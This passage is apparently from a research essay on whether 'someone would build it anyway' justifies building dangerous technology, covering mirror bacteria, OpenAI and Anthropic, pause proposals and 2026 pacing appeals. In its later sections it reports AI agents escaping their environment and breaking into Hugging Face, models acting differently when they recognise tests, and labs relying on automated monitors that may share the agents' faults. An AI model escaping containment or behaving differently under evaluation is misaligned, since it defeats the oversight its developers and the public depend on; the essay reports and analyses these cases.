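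Only a few teams were working towards mirror cells, and some of their leaders joined the warning. Others had little reason to start. A mirror cell might manufacture long-lasting drugs, but chemists can make mirror molecules in other ways. Adamala and colleagues concluded that such limited benefits could not justify the risk.

Adamala and colleagues proposed that research aimed at making mirror bacteria should not be permitted and that funders should refuse to support it. They also wanted to block some of the steps toward making them, including producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA. A determined group would then face several difficult, expensive and slow steps. They did not claim these measures were certain to work, and they recommended research on detection and countermeasures in case prevention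 failed, using mirror molecules but never living mirror cells.

Adamala and her colleagues gave up their own work on mirror cells. "We're saying, 'We're not going to do it,'" she told Zimmer. This was a real sacrifice, but a smaller one than abandoning a nearly finished experiment. A mirror cell was a distant goal that they might never have reached, and much of their expertise was useful for building ordinary synthetic cells. No competitor was close enough to overtake them soon.

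### Objections

Most of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, so one objection is that it would starve. Adamala and colleagues reply that some nutrients have no handedness, and that common bacteria such as *E. coli* grow well on these alone. They think many environments, including the insides of animals, contain enough suitable food. Cooper expected slow growth in the human body. Slow growth may be enough for an infection if nothing kills the bacteria. It is much harder to predict how well they would compete in soil or the sea, so the argument that they would spread around the world is weaker than the argument that they could infect somebody.

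Scientists could also contain the bacteria by making them depend on a chemical that does not exist in nature, much as Roy Curtiss crippled *E. coli* for recombinant DNA research. Adamala and colleagues accept that combining several such dependencies would make escape less likely. But once a safe version existed, someone else could fairly easily remove its safeguards, or use the published method to build a version without any. This is a good reason to stop before the first success, which would make every later attempt easier.

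Some scientists worry that restrictions will spread to harmless research. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory has made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genes into RNA, argued in *Nature* in 2025 for distinguishing mirror molecules from mirror organisms. Adamala and colleagues agree in principle and want no new restrictions on most mirror chemistry or most synthetic cell research. The line is hard to draw because better tools for making mirror proteins also bring a mirror cell closer. A limit on complete sets of components would leave most useful work alone, but regulators would have to decide how complete a set can be before the limit applies.

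By 2026 hardly anyone was openly arguing for making the organism itself. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) takes its title from a remark by John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning and thought that "pretty much everyone" agreed. Ireland adds that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions in June. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) described a possible way to detect mirror organisms, one of the defences that Adamala and colleagues had asked for.

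### Belief, stage or benefit?

The scientists who warned about gene drives in 2014 thought somebody was almost certain to try a CRISPR drive, while those who warned about mirror bacteria in 2024 thought people could still prevent their creation. The calculation from the start of this report shows how much this difference can matter. Suppose a careful group can avert 20% of the harm by taking part and 5% from outside. If the chance that others will build the technology anyway is 95%, taking part does less harm. If the chance is 30%, the group would have to avert more than 71% of the harm to justify taking part, and Adamala and colleagues did not trust any containment to do that.

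Whether scientists believed the research could be stopped depended largely on how far the technology had developed. A rapidly growing number of laboratories already had Cas9 in 2014, whereas a mirror cell required tools that nobody had. Restraint by a few people could not have achieved much with gene drives, but it could achieve a lot with mirror bacteria.

The expected benefits also influenced whether scientists believed the research could be stopped. Esvelt and colleagues thought someone would attempt a gene drive in mosquitoes because it might defeat malaria and dengue. A technology that could save hundreds of thousands of lives a year will attract people and money even if its inventors abstain. Mirror bacteria promised much less, so fewer people had to be persuaded not to make them.

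Esvelt's change of mind about using gene drives against invasive species helps to separate these explanations. CRISPR drives were no harder to build in 2017 than in 2014. He still believed that others could build them, and he had not come to think that scientists would stop. But he now thought that a self-spreading drive would be much harder to confine, and that fighting malaria might justify the risk but conservation did not. What he was willing to support changed because he saw the harm and the benefit differently.

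## AI companies founded on the argument that AI would be built anyway

The biologists who expected somebody to build a gene drive published safeguards and asked for a public debate. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic also expected somebody to build a dangerous technology, but they concluded that they should build it themselves.

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world while the staff earned startup-style pay. The project would also "aggressively support all regulation". Musk replied that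 evening that it was probably worth a conversation. The exchange became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints it.

Altman claimed that someone would build AI and that a particular rival would otherwise build it first. He thought it mattered who built AI and who owned it, so he was not a fatalist. He wrote this before OpenAI existed, so he did not invent the belief afterwards to excuse the company. But he raised the belief and the project in the same email, and may already have wanted to build AI.

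OpenAI's founders thought about safeguards from the start, though they put the laboratory first. In a June 2015 email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, Altman advised holding back a letter on AI regulation until the lab was under way, when he expected more people to support it. In November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, according to emails that OpenAI later published. The board had less power than this plan implied. When it fired Altman in November 2023, the staff rebelled, and he was soon back in charge.

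In 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's co-founders, told their fellow co-founder Elon Musk that they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create a dictatorship with artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. But they thought the company structure Musk wanted could make him a dictator. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions.

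### Reasons for working at the frontier

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to try to build safe AGI itself, but said it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so. It argued that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a detailed case for building the strongest models. The company argued that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how these methods change as models grow. It also expected that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them could prove it.

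Anthropic was less certain than Altman that AI was coming. It wrote that progress "might slow or halt" but would probably continue. The company said it might prefer a slower transition but had to prepare for the one it expected. *Claude's Constitution*, the document by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues that Anthropic uses to shape its models' behaviour, calls the company a "calculated bet" and argues that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier.

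Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay early in 2026 that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was untenable, because other companies would build it nearly as fast, and authoritarian governments would carry on if the democracies stopped. He still thought some restraint was feasible, mostly for other countries. He wanted to restrict exports of advanced chips, which he thought could give democracies a few extra years to build AI carefully.

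Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies systems like ChatGPT, applied the belief to work he had already done. In May 2023, having just left Google, he told the *New York Times* that he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn’t done it, somebody else would have" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). This replacement excuse is probably true over a long enough period, but few researchers worked on neural networks for much of his career, so he may have brought the technology forward by years.

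### What the argument requires

The companies' case has five premises:

1. Powerful AI will arrive whether or not we build it.
2. How much harm it does depends on who leads and how carefully they work.
3. We would be more careful than whoever would otherwise lead.
4. We can do more for safety by building the strongest models than by working from outside.
5. We will prevent more harm than we cause by speeding things up.

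Critics of these companies usually dispute the claim that AI is inevitable, but someone can accept that claim and still reject the conclusion that the companies should build it. One commenter on *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay, argued that the company could think the risk of catastrophe quite high and still justify its behaviour, as long as it believed that it had better safety techniques than its competitors and cared more about using them. That belief justifies the behaviour only if AI is certain to arrive anyway and Anthropic's participation does not make it arrive sooner.

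The condition for joining was 1 − *a* < *p*(1 − *b*), where *p* is the chance that others build the technology anyway, and *a* and *b* are the shares of the harm that the founders can avert from inside and outside. If the company's entry also adds harm *s* by speeding up the work, the left-hand side becomes 1 − *a* + *s*. The table sets *b* at 5%, which favors companies that think outsiders can do little. All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

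| Chance that others build it anyway | Harm added by speeding up | Share of the harm the company must avert |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 8% |
| 97% | 10% | 18% |
| 80% | None | 24% |
| 80% | 10% | 34% |

"Almost definitely" might mean 97%. A company directly controls only its own models, so averting 8% of the harm may be harder than it sounds. Suppose five companies each account for a fifth of the harm, and a new company replaces one of them. If it halves the harm from that company's share, it averts 10% of the total, which is enough as long as it speeds nothing up. If its entry adds 10% to the harm, it has to avert another 8% by influencing its rivals. If it joins the other five without displacing any of them, the entire reduction has to come from its influence on them.

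Anthropic's founders had a better case in 2021 that AI would be built anyway than Altman had in 2015, because OpenAI and Google were by then both building large models. Several of the founders had helped bring this about at OpenAI, where they showed that models improve predictably with more computing power and led the training of GPT-3, one of the first large language models. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, started another competitor, xAI, in 2023. Each new company gave the next founder more reason to think that AI was coming anyway, the reverse of the pattern Jonathan Glover described, in which refusals can encourage further refusals.

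### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a safety team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received close to that share. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of it in the last year.

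The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the team had received 5% of that amount each year while the company's total doubled annually, the team's share of the total would have fallen to about 0.6% by the fourth year.

If OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute at the end, it could have refused the early requests without breaking its word. But in May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and the company disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 people. At the end of July OpenAI told US senators it would still devote 20% of its computing resources to "safety-related research over multiple years", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). That category is much broader than controlling superhuman AI, and a company could count a lot of routine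 testing towards it.

The evidence that Leike's team was short of compute is good. Leike complained publicly that the team was "struggling for compute", and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. However, Kahn's sources were anonymous, and one disagreed with the others about whether the shortage began before the attempt to remove Altman.

Some of the people who cared most about safety left OpenAI. Fortune (2024) named eight other people who left that year, including the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit in April 2024, said he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI responsibly. OpenAI's exit terms required departing employees to accept a ban on criticising the company or forfeit their equity. After a news report exposed the terms, Altman said he had not known about the provision for taking back equity that people had already earned, and that OpenAI had never used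 it.

### Promises to stop

OpenAI's charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would have judged for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious, but to keep the promise it might have had to give up the most valuable product in its industry.

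Altman (2026) leaves the promise out of *Our principles*. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", but he doesn't say what would trigger them. The two-year condition is no longer remote. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that the leading companies expect AI to be running AI research without people by 2027 or 2028.

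Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won the public's attention. Anthropic began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. By holding back, Anthropic probably lost a chance to be first to a huge market, but the public got a similar chatbot within months anyway. This supports the founders' view that one company's restraint achieves little when others are close behind.

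In 2023 Anthropic also planned to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. This plan became its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 the company abandoned its promise to pause if it could not make its models safe, as critics describe in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Anthropic also has a Frontier Safety Roadmap with public goals for security, preventing misuse, making models behave as intended, and policy. These goals can lead to a lot of safety work, but Anthropic does not have to stop development if it misses one.

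The founding argument made a promise like this hard to keep. If rivals will carry on, a company that pauses alone loses its lead, and with it the influence it was founded to have. The same reasoning can justify weakening almost any safeguard that slows the company down, but not those that also improve the product, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably.

That overlap also makes spending on safety hard to measure, because two people could honestly report very different shares for the same budget. Anthropic counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, as safety research, but acknowledges that others dispute this because the method also made models more valuable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing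 AI's risks and informing the public about them, but gives no figure.

### Faster research and outside evaluators

In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of Anthropic based partly on the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, a result that Pistillo and colleagues also cite. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. Recursive self-improvement is the term for AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. At twice the speed, progress that used to take a year takes six months, which leaves half as much time to prepare for it.

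Anthropic gave METR access, which many companies would not have done. In September, Amodei had committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises and report incidents. The commitment did not depend on competitors doing the same. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

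People at these companies now check little of their AI agents' work themselves. According to Pistillo and colleagues, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of the agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. At OpenAI, the monitors passed on between 0.001% and 0.01% of agents' coding sessions for review. The companies therefore rely mostly on AI to check AI. People could not read everything, and automated monitors catch things that a small staff would miss. But no company can yet guarantee that its agents pursue the goals it intends, and the monitors could have the same faults as the agents.

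### Whether a leading company can set norms

The companies reply that they do safety research nobody else could do and raise the standard for everyone. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models, and that safety should progress faster relative to capability. Askell and colleagues say that Anthropic's commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. Amodei calls the aim a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

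The research argument is fairly strong. Some of the behaviour that now worries researchers, such as models recognising a test and acting differently during it, barely existed in weaker systems, and outsiders can study it only if a company gives them access. But the argument justifies having strong models to study, and a company could in principle study them without selling them or rushing to train the next generation. Anthropic did roughly this in 2022. It would say it needs the sales to pay for the next model.

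Some evidence supports the race to the top. OpenAI published its own safety framework within three months of Anthropic's in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were asking companies for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example explains only part of this. Companies can also loosen norms by example. Once the company best known for safety has dropped its promise to pause, competitors will find it easier to refuse to make one.

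### Whether they sped up the race

In November 2026 a group that included the psychologist Steven Pinker and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin signed a statement condemning Anthropic's "reckless bid for technological dominance". The Future of Life Institute, a think tank whose leaders also signed, backed it with a list of grievances. In 2023 Anthropic was privately pitching investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching" while publicly warning that using AI in AI research could make progress dangerously fast. By 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the company's code. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, called Anthropic "the most guilty" of the AI companies on recursive self-improvement.

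METR's measurements do not support the institute's claim that Anthropic has nearly doubled the speed of AI development. METR measured how fast one company's models were improving at one type of task, which cannot show how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic. OpenAI was also automating its research, and by November its research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour.

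Even so, the two companies probably made a difference. They hired many of the field's best researchers, raised enormous sums and showed others what would work. Anthropic itself warned in a 2023 essay that safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

Amodei, who called for slower progress in an essay of September 2026, thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If OpenAI and Anthropic together brought those models forward by that much, they may have lost time that he now values highly. He could answer that extra time was of little use in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. That answer holds if only the early stages had been delayed, but if everything had moved more slowly, researchers would also have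 had longer with the more capable models.

### Developers who did less

The available ratings do not fit well with the idea that believing in inevitability makes people neglect safety. If it did, we would expect the least careful companies to believe in it most. In the summer 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, since updated, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, xAI and Meta a D, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek an F. These grades depend partly on what companies disclose, and the institute campaigns on AI risk, but there is little reason to think it favours Anthropic.

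OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders expected powerful AI to arrive and built their companies around that belief, yet both companies scored better than Meta. Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known scientist at the time, differed from the founders mainly about the danger. He has long dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and someone who thinks that has little reason to pay for safeguards against it, whether or not the technology is inevitable. Believing that a technology will arrive can also lead someone to take its risks seriously. In a 2017 exchange with Musk, Sutskever and Brockman criticised AI experts who ignored safety because they did not really believe they would build AGI.

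But if xAI did less about safety than OpenAI, Musk's beliefs about AI's danger do not explain why. When he founded xAI, he and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and Hagy (2023) describes them racing each other to build a superintelligent AI that would be safe. Musk had worried about the danger longer than almost anyone in the industry.

Competition explains more of xAI's case. A company that starts years behind has to catch up before it can lead, and safety work does not help it much with that. Even the leaders face a similar pressure. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes a prisoner's dilemma in which no company wants to slow down without assurance that the others will not take advantage. In September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell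 after the two companies' leaders called for slower progress. Martin also writes of "a collective fatalism in the industry", meaning the belief that someone will sooner or later invent whatever is possible. The executives he describes have a large financial stake in the belief that nobody can stop, but they are not strictly fatalists, since they hope a slower pace would leave time to get the safeguards right.

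## Calls to pause or pace AI development

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted outsiders to be able to verify that all the main developers had paused, and governments to impose a pause if the companies refused. No leading company paused. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his AI company xAI that July.

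A common reply to calls for a pause was that rivals would continue. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that a pause would push the work to places that had not joined it. One commenter objected that the essay assumed, without argument, that international arms control was impossible. Another asked whether such control was likely when the leaders of the United States, China and Russia all treated AI as a strategic technology they needed. Both had a point, because an agreement can be possible but unlikely.

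In 2023, Amodei objected to a pause on the grounds that models were still too weak to study usefully. This objection was about timing, so he could hold it and still call for slower progress three years later.

### What senators thought possible

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people testified, for 15 hours in all. Leach grouped statements from the hearings into themes, three of which kept recurring: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies building it are serving the country's values.

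William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone could read the algorithms and send the software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of the proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcers. Leach concludes that the industry's talk of inevitability led senators to rule out slowing AI down, which spared them some hard problems.

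Leach's evidence supports only part of this. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker did not get it from Dally. Sam Altman testified at the first hearing, but Leach grants that he never explicitly called AI inevitable. She finds that assumption in the choice he offered between releasing AI gradually and building it in secret before releasing it all at once. Her method can show that senators and executives talked alike, but not who persuaded whom. Blumenthal was also complaining about the lack of rules, and in September 2023 he and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed licensing companies that build advanced general-purpose AI. He still wanted oversight after giving up on a pause, which fits the redirection prediction.

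Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the senators that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". He had also signed the pause letter, so he evidently thought people could resist that incentive.

Leach notes that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable while warning that heavy regulation would stall it. Both claims can be true only if regulation would stall American companies while foreign ones carried on, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

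Presenting AI as inevitable does not always discourage governments from acting. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe earlier research on policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable, then argued that its uncertain future called for leadership and intervention.

### Katja Grace on slowing down

Three months before the pause letter, Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down before examining the idea. Grace, an AI researcher who had written a history of the Asilomar moratorium, described two responses to the fear that someone will build a machine that destroys humanity. One is to build a safer machine first. The other is to try to prevent anyone from building such machines, at least while it is unclear how dangerous they are. She thought the second was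 obvious enough to be "worthy of at least consideration".

Grace listed valuable technologies that people had slowed or stopped, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. She found the genetic modification of people especially telling, because countries had barely pursued it even though it might have made them more competitive and they had no agreement to avoid it.

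These examples show that people sometimes hold back a valuable technology. They are weaker evidence about AI, because many people found cloning repugnant, and neither cloning nor genetic modification promised investors a fortune within a few years. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a later essay on the same forum, suggests that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, and that governments have made efforts on the necessary scale when they had the will. Its author is still fairly pessimistic, especially about international restraint.

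### The employees' statement

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the number rose to 1,171 and then to 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The signatories asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down, but they wanted society to have the option of gaining time, because the companies thought they might be close to automating AI research.

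Their premise was that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This is weaker than saying that nobody can slow down alone, since a company can resist pressure if it is willing to accept the consequences. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further in a personal comment, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. He signed partly to create common knowledge that they might need to coordinate. This is a sensible reason, since people who privately favour slowing down may wrongly assume that their competitors do not.

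### Unstoppable unless everyone stops

The signatories believe that nobody can stop AI unless the main developers act together. As a made-up example, suppose five companies each have an independent 50% chance of building a dangerous system within two years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. If one company drops out, the chance falls only to 94%, so its staff can truthfully say that stopping alone would change little. If four drop out, it falls to 50%, and if all five do, it falls to zero. In reality, companies copy one another, so a leader dropping out might also slow the rest.

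The signatories are not fatalists, because they think joint effort could greatly change how AI turns out. But if everyone waits for someone else to organise the agreement, this belief can have the same result as fatalism.

The kind of agreement that would work depends on what the companies want. If each would rather stop as long as the others do, they mainly need a way to check on one another. If each would secretly prefer to continue while the others stop, they also need penalties. According to Fudan University, Anthropic proposed a pause of the first kind in 2026, in which leading laboratories in several countries would stop at the same time and each verify that the others had stopped.

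*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) calls the transition to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", but describes the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, draws a more cautious conclusion from a similar belief. Axios' *First look* reports that the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but can delay it until 2040. The group proposes a verified slowdown by the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would advance slowly and disclose everything except the models themselves. It makes restraint its main proposal because it expects to use the extra years. Kokotajlo admits that the people the group is advising will probably not listen.

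### September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment they were supposed to work in and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its work on new models, as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for slower AI development in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that no laboratory could "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", because none had adequate ways to give AI good values or to monitor it. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Yet he also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He did not think greatly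 speeding up research was the right choice for the field as a whole.

OpenAI was nevertheless speeding up. It had released its GPT-6 Astra model three days earlier. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, a second post that day reported that researchers got 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day they worked themselves. In mid-August, OpenAI was running more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

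Two days after Pachocki's essay, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. But Hubinger also thought that Anthropic was trying its best, and he did not resign.

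Amodei published his own appeal on 12 September. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and their governments to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The only step Anthropic committed to take alone was admitting outside evaluators. Amodei noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, which is a better reason for not acting alone than competition is. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

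### Objections from Washington, Beijing and the critics

The White House had already rejected the idea. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September. Two days after Amodei's appeal, President Trump said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He accepted that AI needed some regulation but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He soon called the risks a hoax and said that he himself was a sufficient guardrail (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

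Bessent and Trump made different arguments. If the risks are a hoax, as Trump argued, it does not matter whether China would pause. Bessent's argument leaves open whether the United States should slow down if China did too, and the July signatories wanted governments to prepare for that possibility.

China dismissed the appeals as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Amodei had given it some grounds for suspicion, because he wanted China to cooperate on safety while the United States kept restricting exports of advanced chips, and he promised that pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. Baruch had made the Soviet Union a similar offer in 1946, proposing that the United States keep its bombs until controls were working. Still, some cooperation on AI was possible, as the United States and China took steps that September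 towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

Other critics saw self-interest in these calls. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump's allies made this charge. People who wanted stricter rules made it too. The New York legislator Alex Bores said that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. Amodei himself wrote that developers could gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A joint slowdown could even protect the leading companies from newcomers, which gives them a motive to support one. They could still be right about the danger, and Coxon gave up his job over the same concerns.

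### What the companies gave up

The July statement did not commit its signatories to anything. Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public, as Martin notes. Anthropic went ahead with its own sale in November.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had taken several steps alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describe them:

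- for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to make future models more capable;
- it moved the start of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest;
- it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved;
- it paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse.

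Amodei called these steps experiments, so the company can drop them. The training delay still puts it at a real disadvantage. He noted that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and a six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic, whose shares were up about 8% early that day.

The 14-day wait is much less impressive. Amodei thinks the law should initially require 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that AI nobody can stop is six model generations away. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540. Even these figures overstate the delay, since Anthropic's staff and older models can keep working during the wait.

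Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. In the example of five companies, stopping alone lowers the chance of disaster by only three percentage points, but that reduction would matter a great deal if the disaster were extinction. Stopping alone could still backfire if a careless company took a careful one's place.

The usual answer is that a company needs to lead to influence the others. But Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company that is behind can still raise the industry's standards, though less powerfully. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to race for the lead. Amodei would probably oppose a full stop to AI development even if he thought one was feasible, because he wants the benefits of AI and thinks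 people can build it safely.

### Auditors by 31 December

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the risks a hoax, Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force set the first deadlines. By 31 December each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) calls the accord nonbinding, and Faisal notes that missing a date carries no penalty.

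This is a modest test of whether the companies will accept safeguards when their rivals accept them too. A company that misses the deadline cannot easily blame competition, because its main American competitors have agreed to the same date. Meeting the deadline would not show that a company is willing to slow down, since hiring an auditor need not delay a model. Nvidia signed the accord even though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had disagreed with the September appeals. Amodei has proposed a harder test, a law that would let the government or licensed testers block a model's training as well as its release.

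## Experiments on the excuse that someone else would do it

Nobody assigned beliefs at random to the scientists in these cases. Altman called AI unstoppable in the same email in which he proposed building it, so the belief may have led to the project or the other way round. How far a technology has developed can also affect both what scientists believe and what they do, as it did with gene drives and mirror bacteria. Collecting more cases would not remove these problems. Experimenters can avoid them by choosing at random which participants are replaceable, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average.

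### Eight mice and one vote

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) offered people €10 if they agreed to the gassing of a healthy mouse. Some participants decided alone, each about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake. Anyone who agreed received €10, and if one person agreed, all eight mice died. Participants watched a video of the killing before they chose. They learned only afterwards that the mice were surplus laboratory animals, which the breeders would have killed anyway.

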